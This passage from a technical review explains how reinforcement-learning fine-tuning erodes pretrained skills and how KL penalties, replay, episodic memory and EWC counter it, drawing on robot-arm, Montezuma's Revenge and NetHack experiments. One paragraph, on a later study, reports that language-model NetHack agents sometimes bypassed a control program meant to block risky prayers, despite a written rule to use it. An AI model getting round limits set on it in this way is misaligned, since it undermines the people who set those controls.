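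$$0.05 \ln\frac{0.05}{0.95} + 0.95 \ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} = 0.9 \ln 19 \approx 2.65$$

in nats, the unit of divergence when the logarithms are natural. The penalty would fall to zero if the arm went back to pushing 95 per cent of the time, so its gradient pulls towards the wrong action. Replay by behavioural cloning has no term for this state, because the store contains no shut drawers. It can affect the state only indirectly, through parameters that the pull and the grasp share.

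We can work out how much reward it takes to overcome this pull if we treat the state in isolation. Let $p$ be the probability of pulling and $\Delta$ the extra return that pulling earns over pushing. The policy that best balances reward against penalty satisfies

$$\Delta\, p(1-p) = \lambda\,(p - 0.05)$$

If $\Delta$ equals $\lambda$, the best compromise is to pull only 22 per cent of the time. To keep $p$ at 0.95, $\Delta$ must be about 19 times $\lambda$. Early in fine-tuning, $\Delta$ may be far smaller than that, particularly if opening the drawer brings little reward until the arm can also move the cylinder.

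The same penalty does little harm with an imperfect cloning gap. The agent also reaches some far states from the beginning, and kickstarting protects its behaviour whenever it does. This is why the method can do well in NetHack and fail on a task with a state coverage gap.

### Episodic memory

Episodic memory keeps old experience in the replay buffer and stops new data from overwriting it. Each stored item contains a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state. In the robot experiments, Wołczyk and colleagues filled 10,000 of the buffer's 100,000 places with old experience. If the algorithm samples evenly from a full buffer, about 13 of the 128 items in each batch come from the old stages. The training data therefore always includes some far states, however badly the arm is doing with the drawer.

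The agent learns from these items by ordinary reinforcement learning, without a penalty for departing from the old policy, so it can find a better grasp than the recorded one. But the recorded rewards have to be right for the new task too. If the old task rewarded the arm for putting the cylinder on the left and the new task requires it on the right, the recorded rewards will train the agent to put it on the wrong side.

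Episodic memory needs an off-policy learner because an older policy chose the stored actions. An on-policy algorithm such as REINFORCE estimates its update correctly only if the current policy produced the actions. Suppose a robot arm now closes its gripper in some state 10 per cent of the time, while the old policy did so 90 per cent of the time. The stored data for that state then contain the action nine times as often as the current policy would choose it, and the returns that follow also depend on the old policy's later choices.

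An off-policy critic avoids this. It learns $Q(s,a)$ from the stored reward and next state, which remain valid whichever policy chose $a$, and uses the current policy to choose the next action. The robot experiments used an off-policy algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC). The NetHack and Montezuma's Revenge experiments used forms of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which has no replay buffer. Wołczyk and colleagues warn that PPO might become unstable if trained on off-policy data. They add that even with SAC, episodic memory seems to work poorly in conventional continual learning.

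An alternative is to correct the stored data. Each item can be weighted by $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)/\mu(a \mid s)$, where $\mu$ is the policy that made the recording, so an action counts less if the current policy would seldom take it. These weights multiply over a sequence of steps, so ten ratios of 2 give a weight of 1,024. Rolnick and colleagues used the V-trace algorithm, which caps each ratio. This adds some bias but improves stability. With that correction, an actor-critic agent built for nearly fresh data also learned from old recordings.

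### Elastic weight consolidation

EWC puts its penalty on the parameters themselves:

$$L_{\mathrm{EWC}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k F_k\,(\theta_k - \theta_{*,k})^2$$

Here $\theta_{*,k}$ is the value of parameter $k$ at the end of pre-training, and $F_k$ measures how strongly that parameter affected the old policy's behaviour. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced the method in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They compare the penalty to a spring that anchors each parameter to its old value and is stiffer for parameters that matter more.

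With EWC, the engineer needs old data only once, to calculate each parameter's importance, and can then discard the data. During fine-tuning, the computer stores three numbers per parameter: its current value, its old value and its importance. For the NetHack network, which has 33 million parameters, the old values and importances add 66 million numbers. The penalty is a simple sum over parameters, and Wołczyk and colleagues suggest EWC when computation is the tightest constraint.

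The formula looks quite different from the KL penalties, but it approximates one of them. Let $K(\theta)$ be the average of $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_* \| \pi_\theta)$ over the old states, which is what replay by behavioural cloning estimates from its store. At $\theta = \theta_*$ the two policies agree, so $K$ is zero. A divergence cannot be negative, so this is also its minimum, and its slope there is zero. The first term left in a Taylor expansion around $\theta_*$ is therefore the quadratic one:

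$$K(\theta) = \frac{1}{2}(\theta-\theta_*)^{\top} F\,(\theta-\theta_*) + \text{terms of third order and higher}$$

The matrix $F$ is the *Fisher information matrix*,

$$F = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \text{old}}\;\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_*}\left[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)^{\top}\right]_{\theta=\theta_*}$$

Dropping the higher-order terms and the off-diagonal entries of $F$ leaves the EWC penalty. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets out this derivation for language-generating policies, as a step towards a method that needs less computation and does not calculate $F$. Kirkpatrick and colleagues had already derived the same penalty using Bayesian reasoning, by approximating the probability distribution over parameter settings, given the old data, with a bell-shaped distribution centred on $\theta_*$.

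The quadratic approximation gets less accurate as the parameters move away from their old values. Suppose that in a single state the old policy closes the gripper with probability 0.9, and the only parameter is the logit of that probability. If the probability falls to 0.88, the exact divergence is 0.0020 nats and the quadratic formula gives 0.0019. If it falls to 0.5, the exact divergence is 0.37 nats, but the formula gives only 0.22. The error is larger for a more confident policy. For a drop from 0.98 to 0.5, the exact divergence is 0.60 nats and the formula gives 0.15. When the policy performs a skill with near certainty, the divergence has little curvature at $\theta_*$, so EWC's penalty is weak and underestimates the damage from a large parameter change.

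Keeping only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix causes a different error, because it ignores how changes in several parameters combine. For the two-parameter agent that fetches an apple, the logit for going right is $-cw+b$ on the way to the apple and $cw+b$ on the way home. With $c=0.5$, lowering $w$ by 1 and raising $b$ by 0.5 makes the agent more likely to go right on the way out and changes nothing on the way home. The agent needs exactly this update, and the full Fisher matrix for the way home gives it zero penalty. Raising $w$ by 1 and $b$ by 0.5 makes the agent more likely to go right on the way home, which is harmful. The full matrix gives this update a penalty of $\tfrac{1}{2}q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the old probability of going right on the way home. The diagonal version gives both updates a penalty of $\tfrac{1}{4}q(1-q)$, which is too high for the harmless update and too low for the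 harmful one.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested the approximation by adding random noise to the parameters of a trained Atari agent. The agent tolerated the noise better when the more important parameters received less of it, so the importances do carry useful information. The researchers then added noise only in directions that, according to the Fisher matrix, should not affect the output at all. This did as much harm as the noise shaped by importance. They concluded that the method is overconfident that certain parameters are unimportant.

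Because EWC penalizes changes to the parameters, it affects behaviour in every state, including those where the drawer is shut. If pulling the handle well requires changing parameters that also control the grasp, the penalty slows learning to pull. The right $\lambda$ also varies widely between tasks. Kirkpatrick and colleagues used 400 on Atari, while Wołczyk and colleagues, whose formula omits the factor of one half, used 100 on the robot tasks and 2 million in NetHack.

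| Method | What it stores during fine-tuning | Extra work at each update | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay by behavioural cloning | Old states and the old policy's action probabilities | Another batch through the current network | Stored old states |
| Kickstarting | A frozen copy of the old network | The old network runs on the new batch | States the agent visits now |
| Episodic memory | Old states, actions, rewards and next states | Little, if old items take places in the usual batch | Stored old states, through the reinforcement-learning loss |
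| EWC | The old parameters and their importances | A sum over all parameters | The parameters, and through them every state |

### Why usually only the actor gets protection

In an actor-critic agent, each of the three penalties could apply to the actor, the critic or both. Wołczyk and colleagues applied them only to the actor. The actor alone selects the arm's movements, and the critic is used only in training, so a critic that forgets the value of a grasp does not directly impair grasping. The NetHack policy had no trained critic to preserve, because it came from imitation, which does not train one. The researchers therefore first trained a critic for 500 million game steps with the rest of the network frozen.

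But an unprotected critic can have wrong values on far states, and once the agent reaches them, the critic gives the actor wrong updates that the penalty on the actor must counteract. Wołczyk and colleagues acknowledge that preserving the critic might allow faster retraining on old tasks. Rolnick and colleagues protected the critic with a second penalty on changes in the predicted values of replayed states. Their agents repeatedly returned to the same tasks and kept learning them, so an accurate critic was more useful there. With episodic memory, the critic cannot be left unprotected, because the old data train both the critic and the actor.

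### Separate parameters for each task

*Parameter isolation* methods prevent interference between tasks by reserving parameters for each one. Progressive networks add new parameters for each new task, while PackNet freezes part of the existing network after each task. Training a robot on a drawer task then cannot alter the parameters that its grasp depends on.

But the agent must know which task it is performing to use the right parameters, and it normally gets this from a label such as "drawer" or "grasp". Within one attempt at the drawer task, the arm would have to switch from the drawer parameters to the grasp parameters at the right moment. Wołczyk and colleagues could have supplied a label in their robot tasks, where the environment signals each stage, but NetHack isn't divided into stages. A player may fight, look for food and explore within the same few turns.

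An agent can sometimes infer the task label. Kirkpatrick and colleagues' Atari agent had a few parameters specific to each game, and it identified the game with a statistical model of the screen's pixels. Giving it the true label improved its score only modestly. But Atari games look very different, so they are much easier to tell apart than the stages of one continuous task.

EWC needs less information. To fix the anchor values and calculate the importances, the engineer must know when the old task ended. In fine-tuning, the only such moment is the end of pre-training, which the engineer always knows.

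### History

These methods are older than the research on forgetting in fine-tuning, and some were designed for other purposes. Kirkpatrick and colleagues developed EWC for learning a series of tasks. In their main reinforcement-learning test, an agent played ten Atari games in turn and scored one point for each game it played at human level. Without EWC, the total stayed below 1. With EWC, the agent learned several games, though it did not match ten separate networks. On a series of digit-recognition tasks, a penalty with equal weight on every parameter also reduced forgetting, but the network could not learn the second task properly.

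Schmitt and colleagues developed kickstarting in 2018 to make training faster. A new, larger "student" network imitated an older "teacher" while learning from its own rewards. On a suite of 30 tasks, the student reached the teacher's final score in about 1 billion frames, while the teacher had taken 10 billion. The student did not inherit the teacher's parameters, so it started with no skills to forget. Researchers later used the same imitation loss to preserve the skills of a network being fine-tuned.

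Rolnick and colleagues introduced CLEAR in the same year. It combines off-policy replay with behavioural cloning, usually with equal amounts of new and replayed data. They trained an agent on three tasks in a repeating cycle and averaged its score over the whole of training. On a keys-and-doors task, ordinary training scored 10.9, replay without cloning 16.6, and the full method 18.1. Training on all three tasks at once scored 20.6, so the network had enough capacity for all of them, and most of the loss came from the order of the data. CLEAR's buffer holds a sample of everything the agent has done so far, so cloning also pulls the agent towards its early attempts at the current task. A fine-tuning method that clones only pre-training data avoids this.

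AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, applied the idea at a large scale. According to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019), the agents first learned to predict human players' actions from recorded games, then trained by reinforcement learning to win against a mixture of opponents. During this second stage, a KL penalty kept the policy close to the one learned from human play. Packt Hub, a technology news site, reported that the agents needed human strategies so that they would keep exploring them in self-play. Staying close to the initial policy was reasonable because, according to developers quoted by Packt Hub, it already played better than 84 per cent of active players.

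In Video PreTraining, the Minecraft agent stalled without a KL penalty. The penalty pulled the agent towards a policy that could already gather wood, so it did not hinder the first steps. This is good evidence for using a KL penalty when the pretrained policy can already take the first steps, but it would not justify one for a robot arm that has never been trained on drawers.

### Preserving mistakes

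All three penalties keep the agent close to the old policy wherever they apply, so if that policy is poor, they preserve its mistakes. Wołczyk and colleagues list this as a limitation of their study. Schmitt and colleagues had measured the effect with a teacher that scored 39.7. With a constant kickstarting weight of 1, the teacher helped a large student at first but then held it near the teacher's own level, and the student reached only 41.2. A large student that learned without a teacher eventually scored 51.9.

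The usual remedy is to reduce the weight over time. When Schmitt and colleagues lowered it steadily from 1 to zero over the first 2 billion of 10 billion frames, the student reached 60.8. The result depended heavily on the schedule, since starting at 2 and taking 4 billion frames gave 50.3, slightly worse than having no teacher. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* describes a similar schedule for a large robot model. One version uses a frozen reference policy and the other uses stored demonstrations. In both, the weight stays constant for 100,000 steps and reaches zero at 300,000.

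Reducing the penalty's weight during training is risky while the agent still has far states to reach. If the arm needs 400,000 steps to open the drawer and the penalty disappears after 300,000, the grasp is unprotected for the last 100,000. In NetHack, Wołczyk and colleagues reduced the kickstarting weight exponentially, halving it about every 35,000 updates, but kept the weight for behavioural-cloning replay fixed. A fixed weight is easier to justify for replay because replay restrains the agent only on old states, where the engineer has more reason to trust the old policy.

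Episodic memory is less prone to this problem because a recorded failure comes with its low reward, so the agent can learn to avoid the action instead of copying it. For the penalties, an automatic search could in principle set the weight. Schmitt and colleagues used one to choose a separate weight for each of several teachers, and it quickly reduced an incompetent teacher's weight to zero. However, that search compared the scores of agents that were already practising the tasks in question. An arm that has not yet opened the drawer earns no score for its grasp, so this kind of search cannot determine whether the old grasp is worth keeping.

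## What happens in NetHack, Montezuma's Revenge and a robotic task sequence?

Wołczyk and colleagues (2024) tested these retention methods on a simulated robot arm, the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and the dungeon game NetHack. In each environment, they compared the methods with vanilla fine-tuning, which uses the reward alone, and with training from scratch, which starts from random parameters. The networks were small, and the largest, used for NetHack, had 33 million parameters.

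The robot and the Atari agent had a state coverage gap, because their pre-training left out the start of the task. The NetHack agent had an imperfect cloning gap, because it imperfectly copied a program that plays from the first move.

### A robot arm with four jobs

In *RoboticSequence*, the arm has to do four jobs in one attempt: hammer in a nail, push an object to a given place, pull a bolt out of a wall, and push an object around a wall. It has up to 200 steps for each job and starts the next as soon as it finishes one. Start and goal positions vary between attempts. The pre-trained policy could do the last two jobs every time but had never practised the first two. The first two jobs therefore make up the close states, and the last two make up the far states.

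Wołczyk and colleagues trained the arm with SAC and ran each experiment at least 20 times. With replay by behavioural cloning, the arm completed all four jobs in about 80 per cent of attempts, which requires about 95 per cent success at each job if the four chances are equal and independent. Episodic memory came second and EWC third. Vanilla fine-tuning did much worse than all three and was almost indistinguishable from training from scratch, even though the arm could do half the task before fine-tuning began.

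While the vanilla agent learned to hammer and push, its success with the bolt and the wall collapsed, and it improved only slowly once it reached those jobs. With each of the three retention methods, the agent either kept the old skills or recovered part of them.

The network had a separate output layer for each job, so practice with the hammer did not train the output layer for the wall. The damage must have come through the hidden layers, which all four jobs shared. The critic also treated the end of each job as the end of an episode, so the value of hammering in the nail did not depend on what the arm could do afterwards. This rules out a feedback loop in which losing a later skill makes the earlier steps less rewarding, so interference and a lack of data from the later jobs were enough to destroy the skill.

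The main conclusions also held in a second sequence, in which the arm had to place an object on a shelf, push another back, and close a window and a door. EWC did considerably better there than in the first sequence.

### Relearning a skill in a different way

Wołczyk and colleagues tested whether the vanilla agent regains its old skill or learns a new one. They recorded the states the pre-trained policy visited and the actions it took while pushing the object around the wall. At several points in fine-tuning, they computed the log-likelihood of those actions under the current policy, which measures how likely it still was to take them in the same states.

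After 100,000 steps, the policy still gave a high probability to some of the recorded actions in part of the state space, but its success rate had already fallen to zero. The job requires a long series of correct movements, so the policy fails if it loses some of them. After 500,000 steps, the log-likelihood of the recorded actions had collapsed on all the recordings. The agent later relearned the job, but the log-likelihoods never returned to their original values. Wołczyk and colleagues conclude that the agent had learned a different policy.

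This measurement is limited because SAC rewards some randomness in the agent's movements, and a policy that made the same push less precisely would also give the recorded actions a lower likelihood. As a second check, the researchers ran the old recordings through the network during fine-tuning and compared its internal activations with the original ones. In the policy's early layers, the activations changed quickly at first and then became more similar to the originals as the arm returned to its old jobs. The activations in the policy's later layers and in the critic did not return toward the originals. The new solution was therefore different from the old one, although it may have reused some of the early processing.

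Another test suggests that the hidden layers hold some of the useful knowledge. Wołczyk and colleagues reset the last layer of the policy and critic before fine-tuning, so the agent began by acting randomly even on the tasks it had practised. All the methods did worse than without the reset, but with cloning or EWC the agent still learned faster than a new network. Vanilla fine-tuning learned much more slowly than cloning and EWC but eventually caught up. The gap was probably smaller than without the reset because the agent had to learn a new policy in any case, so there was less to protect.

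### Room 7 of Montezuma's Revenge

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player moves through the rooms of an Aztec temple, avoiding traps and collecting keys and treasure. Rewards are so rare that an agent can play for a long time without getting any. Wołczyk and colleagues used PPO with an exploration bonus called random network distillation. One network learns to predict the outputs of another network whose parameters are random and fixed. The first network's errors are large on unfamiliar screens, so the agent gets a bonus for finding such screens.

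Pre-training covered only Room 7 and the rooms that follow it on the usual route. Fine-tuning then began in Room 1, so the close states were in the first six rooms. To measure the old skill, the researchers started agents in Room 7 at intervals during training. The game's own rewards were too sparse for this, so they counted an attempt as a success if the agent earned a coin, picked up a new item, or left through a different exit from the one it entered by.

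Under vanilla fine-tuning, the success rate in Room 7 fell considerably while the agent was still learning the earlier rooms. After about 20 million steps, the agent began to reach Room 7 in normal play and the success rate started to rise, but it never returned to the pre-trained level. With cloning or EWC, the success rate stayed close to that level throughout.

The timing is good evidence for forgetting on unvisited states, since the skill decayed while the agent had no data from the room and improved once it had some. The overall returns of cloning and vanilla fine-tuning also began to diverge at about 20 million steps. The two agents had progressed similarly until then, so rehearsing the far rooms did not noticeably slow learning in the close ones.

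With EWC, the agent kept its skill in Room 7 and learned faster than with vanilla fine-tuning, but its return levelled off at a lower value. Preserving a far skill therefore does not guarantee a good final result. The EWC penalty may have restricted the agent in rooms where it still had to learn.

Wołczyk and colleagues repeated the experiment with pre-training that began at three other rooms. Each time, the vanilla agent's success rate in the chosen room dropped as soon as fine-tuning started. Cloning reduced the drop in every room except Room 14 and led to a higher return than vanilla fine-tuning in all three cases.

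Vanilla fine-tuning retained something useful in this game. The agent left the first room quickly, even though its pre-training had never included that room, while an agent trained from scratch took a long time to leave the first two. The cloning agent later visited a wider range of rooms than the vanilla agent, which spent much of its time in a few rooms such as Room 9. Wołczyk and colleagues infer that an agent can also lose its ability to explore.

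### NetHack

NetHack generates a new dungeon for every game, so an agent has to learn general skills such as fighting and finding food rather than memorise a route. Wołczyk and colleagues used only the Human Monk, a character that can do well without managing its inventory. The agent chose among 120 actions, and its reward was the increase in the game's score. Early in a game, the score comes mostly from killing monsters and reaching new levels.

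In earlier work, Tuyls and colleagues (2023) had pre-trained the policy to imitate 115 billion steps of play by the rule-based program AutoAscend. The policy scored 5,218 on average but rarely left the first level, so the researchers treated that level as the close states and everything below it as the far states. They fine-tuned the policy with an asynchronous version of PPO, then played 1,000 games with the final version from each run.

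| Agent | Mean score | Dungeon level | Turns played | Scout score (map squares revealed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained policy | 5,218 | – | – | – |
| Training from scratch | 776 | 1.06 | 6,696 | 371 |
| Vanilla fine-tuning | 647 | 1.02 | 7,756 | 150 |
| Fine-tuning with EWC | 3,976 | 1.41 | 16,725 | 720 |
| Fine-tuning with behavioural cloning | 7,610 | 1.70 | 22,895 | 959 |
| Fine-tuning with kickstarting | 10,588 | 2.66 | 24,436 | 1,551 |

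The policy lost 88 per cent of its score under vanilla fine-tuning and ended up slightly worse than an agent with no pre-training. EWC limited the loss to 24 per cent. Cloning raised the original score by 46 per cent, and kickstarting doubled it, which was a record for a neural network at the time. Some kickstarted games reached 50,000 points, while a substantial number ended at around 1,000.

To test the agents directly on far states, Wołczyk and colleagues let AutoAscend play until it first entered level 4, saved the game, and let each one continue from there. They prepared 200 such games and counted only the points the agent added. They prepared another 200 for Sokoban, a side branch of the dungeon where the player solves puzzles by pushing boulders into pits, and counted the pits the agent filled.

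On level 4, cloning and kickstarting both improved the score consistently, while EWC helped only temporarily. In Sokoban, the agent lost the skill with vanilla fine-tuning and had trouble keeping it with kickstarting, but kept it with cloning. Sokoban is the better test of retention because filling pits brings no immediate reward, so an agent that can still do it has probably kept the skill from pre-training. Level 4 provides frequent rewards, so an agent can improve there by learning something new.

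The saved games also have a limitation, because AutoAscend played up to the save. An agent that reached level 4 by itself might arrive with different equipment or less health. The tests therefore measure how well an agent continues from a position that a strong player reached.

The two tests do not fully explain why the vanilla agent's score collapsed. The pre-trained policy rarely left the first level, so it probably earned most of its 5,218 points there. If so, the vanilla agent could only fall to 647 points by also losing much of its skill on the first level, where it was collecting data all along. This may be partly because a single level contains both close and far states. The vanilla agent's games ended after about 7,800 turns, while the kickstarted agent's lasted more than three times as long. Late in a long game, an agent has to deal with hunger and with situations it never meets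 if it dies early. The reinforcement learning itself may also have been unstable on states the agent visited often. The experiments on Room 7 and the robot arm show forgetting on unvisited states more clearly because the researchers knew exactly what the pre-training had left out.

### Kickstarting and cloning in practice

Kickstarting suits NetHack because the pre-trained policy learned from complete games, including their first moves, so it chooses reasonable actions on the first level.

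In the robotic sequence, kickstarting would keep the arm close to the pre-trained network's outputs for hammering a nail, a task the network was never trained on. The output layer for hammering had presumably received no training either, so the arm would be copying arbitrary movements. The early rooms of Montezuma's Revenge present the same problem. Cloning puts no penalty on these states.

Wołczyk and colleagues report kickstarting results only for NetHack because, they write, the method "fails completely" when there is a state coverage gap. The explanation is convincing, but without the numbers readers cannot tell how thoroughly they tuned the method. A small kickstarting penalty that faded quickly might have done less harm.

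With kickstarting, the agent forgets how to play Sokoban because the penalty covers only the states it visits, and at first it rarely gets past the early levels to reach Sokoban. By the time the agent gets deeper, the penalty may also be too weak to help. The penalty's weight started at 0.5 and would have decayed to about 0.04 after 500 million game steps if each update used 128 sequences of 32 steps, as the listed settings suggest. Cloning, in contrast, trained the agent on Sokoban play from AutoAscend's games throughout training.

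Yet preserving the Sokoban skill did not help the cloning agent in complete games, where it reached level 1.70 on average and scored 0.00 on the Sokoban measure. The kickstarted agent scored 0.04, probably because it got deeper into the dungeon. Wołczyk and colleagues argue that the skill matters in the long run because completing Sokoban gives the player equipment that is crucial later in the game, but none of their agents played well enough to benefit. Kickstarting did better on the new task in this experiment, although it lost the Sokoban skill that cloning kept. The researchers suggest combining the two methods, and they recommend trying both when it is unclear which kind of gap an agent has.

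### How much of the NetHack gain comes from retention?

In the NetHack runs with a retention penalty, Wołczyk and colleagues also switched off the entropy bonus, a small reward for spreading probability over many actions. The bonus normally stops an agent from settling on one behaviour too early, but it can weaken good habits in an agent that already plays well. Vanilla fine-tuning kept the bonus, which may explain some of the vanilla agent's loss of skill.

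The bonus was small. With 120 actions and a weight of 0.001, it could add at most about 0.005 to the objective per step, while the kickstarted agent earned about 0.27 points per step. But its effect builds up over hundreds of millions of steps, so it could still matter in the many situations where the choice of action makes no clear difference to the score. A run of vanilla fine-tuning without the bonus would have shown whether it mattered, but the researchers do not report one.

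The EWC runs also had the bonus switched off, but they averaged 3,976 points, below the pre-trained policy's score, despite EWC's partial protection against forgetting. Unless EWC itself did harm, removing the bonus cannot explain why cloning and kickstarting outscored the pre-trained policy.

Wołczyk and colleagues also froze the encoders, the parts of the network that process the screen and messages, to stabilize training. They mention this when describing the retention methods, but it is unclear whether they also froze the encoders in vanilla fine-tuning. If they did not, the retention runs had extra protection against forgetting, because frozen parameters cannot change.

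A further complication affects only cloning, whose stored games came from AutoAscend, a better player than the pre-trained policy. The method's formula uses the pre-trained policy's action probabilities as targets, but it is unclear whether the NetHack runs did, because their description mentions only that the penalty used AutoAscend's trajectories. If the targets were AutoAscend's moves, the penalty also taught the agent things the pre-trained policy had not learned. Even if the targets were the pre-trained policy's probabilities, the recorded games gave the agent constant practice on deep levels it could not have reached by itself.

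An imitation penalty can raise scores without preventing any forgetting. In Hambro and colleagues (2022), which Wołczyk and colleagues cite, agents that started with random parameters, and so had no skills to lose, scored 2,090 with kickstarting and 2,809 with cloning. Wołczyk and colleagues' own agent, trained from scratch without imitation, scored 776, but it used a different network, so the comparison is rough.

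The kickstarting result is less open to this objection. During fine-tuning, the agent used no AutoAscend games and imitated only its starting policy. Copying a policy that scores 5,218 cannot explain a score of 10,588, so the agent must have learned the rest from the reward. The kickstarting penalty probably kept the policy good enough to learn this way. This supports the claim that preserving the original behaviour helped, but it does not show that the behaviour worth preserving was on far states, since the penalty acts on the states the agent visits.

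The comparison between kickstarting and cloning is also uneven, because the two methods differed in which states they used, how heavily they weighted the penalty and whether that weight declined. The kickstarted agent may have scored higher partly because its penalty gradually declined, which left it free to improve.

### NetHack results since 2024

*Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment*, a later post in ICLR Blogposts, questions whether the game's score is a good measure of progress. Monsters keep appearing on every level, so an agent can collect points indefinitely on the easy levels without getting any closer to winning. The post recommends the scout score, which increases whenever the player sees a new square of the map. Wołczyk and colleagues had defended the game score as a reliable proxy, and their data support this for ranking methods, because their five trained agents come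 in the same order by both scores. But the agents' progress was limited, since the best one reached level 2.66 on average in a game with more than 50 levels.

The strongest recent results for agents trained by reinforcement learning did not involve fine-tuning a pre-trained policy. In *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments*, Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues (2025) trained agents in which a controller chooses between several specialised behaviours, such as gaining points and recovering health. The agents trained for 30 billion steps over about two weeks, whereas Wołczyk and colleagues could run about 500 million steps in a day. Henaff and colleagues claim a new record for game score with a version that also used rewards derived from a language model. They plot their scores as curves, use a slightly modified set of actions and do not compare against a fine-tuned imitation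 policy, so it is hard to say whether they beat 10,588, or by how much.

Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*, extended this approach by letting the controller blend several rewards, and they trained for 40 billion steps. They claim the best results so far at reaching various parts of the dungeon. However, they trained for scout score, so their results are not comparable with the 2024 scores either. As far as they know, only humans have completed the game.

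Some of the researchers behind the 2024 study have since studied language models. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models in NetHack without any training on the game. The models averaged 84 points when they chose individual keystrokes and 318 when they could call ready-made programs for tasks such as exploring or fighting. The researchers also trained two smaller models with PPO, and dungeon depth improved much more when the models had access to the programs than when they did not. They were studying how the kinds of action available to a model affect learning, and did not replicate the forgetting experiment.

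Some language-model agents can score much higher. *Agent Plasticity* (2026) describes two games by Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, at different stages of a study of how agents improve with experience. The model scored 576 in the earlier game and 25,822 in the later one. The agent had a control program that blocked prayers when they were too risky, and after the first stage it also had a written rule to pray only through that program. Later agents still sometimes bypassed the program and died while praying. One game at each stage is little evidence of average performance, especially since a kickstarted agent with 33 million parameters sometimes scored 50,000.

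None of these later studies repeats the comparison between vanilla fine-tuning and retention methods starting from the same pre-trained NetHack policy. The estimate of the effect's size in this game therefore depends on the 2024 experiment, which has unresolved differences between runs.

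## What makes the forgetting worse or milder?

Wołczyk and colleagues rearranged their sequence of robot jobs in several ways to find out what affects the loss of old skills. Their main measure is *forward transfer*, which compares a fine-tuned agent with one that starts from random parameters. Let $p(t)$ be the fine-tuned agent's success rate on a job at time $t$, $p^b(t)$ the success rate of the agent trained from scratch, and $T$ the length of training. Then

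$$\text{Forward transfer} = \frac{\text{AUC} - \text{AUC}^b}{1 - \text{AUC}^b}, \qquad \text{AUC} = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T p(t)\,dt, \qquad \text{AUC}^b = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T p^b(t)\,dt$$

AUC, the area under the curve, is the average success rate over the whole of training. Forward transfer is 1 if the fine-tuned agent succeeds throughout, 0 if pre-training brings no benefit, and negative if pre-training slows learning. If the fine-tuned agent averages 0.7 and an agent trained from scratch averages 0.4, forward transfer is 0.5. The measure doesn't distinguish between keeping a skill and relearning it quickly, since both raise the average.

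### A longer wait before the old skills

The pre-trained robot arm could pull a bolt out of a wall and push an object around a wall. Wołczyk and colleagues put one to four unfamiliar tasks before these two. They began with pushing an object to a given place, then added hammering a nail, closing a tap and closing a window. The table gives forward transfer for pushing the object around the wall, with 90 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

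| Unfamiliar jobs first | Vanilla fine-tuning | EWC | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 (−0.19 to 0.43) | 0.88 (0.84 to 0.91) | 0.93 (0.89 to 0.96) |
| 2 | 0.17 (−0.21 to 0.44) | 0.65 (0.44 to 0.82) | 0.97 (0.97 to 0.98) |
| 3 | 0.10 (−0.03 to 0.23) | 0.64 (0.50 to 0.75) | 0.98 (0.98 to 0.98) |
| 4 | 0.00 (−0.16 to 0.10) | 0.62 (0.48 to 0.75) | 0.97 (0.97 to 0.98) |

With vanilla fine-tuning, a single unfamiliar job is enough to lose most of the benefit of pre-training. The estimates fall as the wait gets longer, but the intervals overlap so much that this could be noise. The bolt job shows a similar decline, from 0.28 (0.01 to 0.46) to 0.03 (0.00 to 0.08). The gap between vanilla fine-tuning and cloning is much clearer, because the top of the vanilla interval is well below the bottom of the cloning interval for both jobs at every length.

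Some of the uncertainty may come from the formula for forward transfer. Dividing by $1 - \text{AUC}^b$ magnifies noise when the agent trained from scratch does well, which is more likely in a short sequence. A difference of 0.1 in average success gives a forward transfer of 0.125 if that agent averages 0.2, but 0.33 if it averages 0.7.

Wołczyk and colleagues describe the decline under EWC as small, which seems to understate it. Forward transfer fell from 0.88 to 0.62 on the wall job and from 0.77 to 0.46 on the bolt job. On the wall job, nearly all of the drop came when they added the hammer job. The single unfamiliar job in the shortest sequence was also a pushing job, so it may have needed less change to the parameters than hammering did. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of a longer wait from the effect of the kind of job that fills it. The apple-fetching example isolates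 the wait better, because only the distance to the apple changed, and forgetting still grew.

### When the old skills come first

Another version of the main experiment used the same four jobs and pre-trained skills, but the arm started with the two familiar jobs and then had to hammer and push. The arm did not forget, and vanilla fine-tuning did as well as the retention methods or slightly better.

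This control rules out several other explanations. If the pre-trained network were a bad starting point for further training, or if an inaccurate critic ruined the actor at the start, the skills should have decayed in this order too. If cloning and EWC worked by making training more stable in general, they should also have helped here. The order mattered because every attempt now began with the bolt, which let the arm practise its old skills from the first episode and correct any damage the later jobs caused.

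The control covers only skills that the new task uses, since the arm could still lose any others in either order.

Wołczyk and colleagues also placed the familiar jobs in the middle, after hammering and before pushing. The methods ranked as they had in the original order, although EWC came close to cloning. On the final, unfamiliar pushing job, agents with a retention method did much better than the vanilla agent, which did better than one trained from scratch. Part of this advantage comes from extra practice, since an arm that still has its middle skills reaches the last job much sooner. Even so, the result shows that protecting old skills can help an agent learn later ones.

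Order also matters in supervised learning. *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026) describes a network that learned two similar tasks and four dissimilar ones in sequence, and forgot more of the first task when the task similar to it came later. A similar task probably repairs some of the earlier damage, much as returning to far states does for the robot.

### How different the states are

Wołczyk and colleagues varied the difference between close and far states by making the arm do the bolt and wall jobs twice. They added a constant $c$ to its observations the first time and left them normal the second time. The arm had practised only the normal version. It forgot nothing with $c = 0.01$, part of its skill with $c = 0.1$, and everything with $c = 1$ or $c = 10$. They consider this initial evidence that even small differences between close and far states may cause forgetting.

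A larger shift also makes the old skill less useful in the first half, so the arm probably takes longer to return to normal observations. The experiment therefore changes both how long that return takes and how similar the states are.

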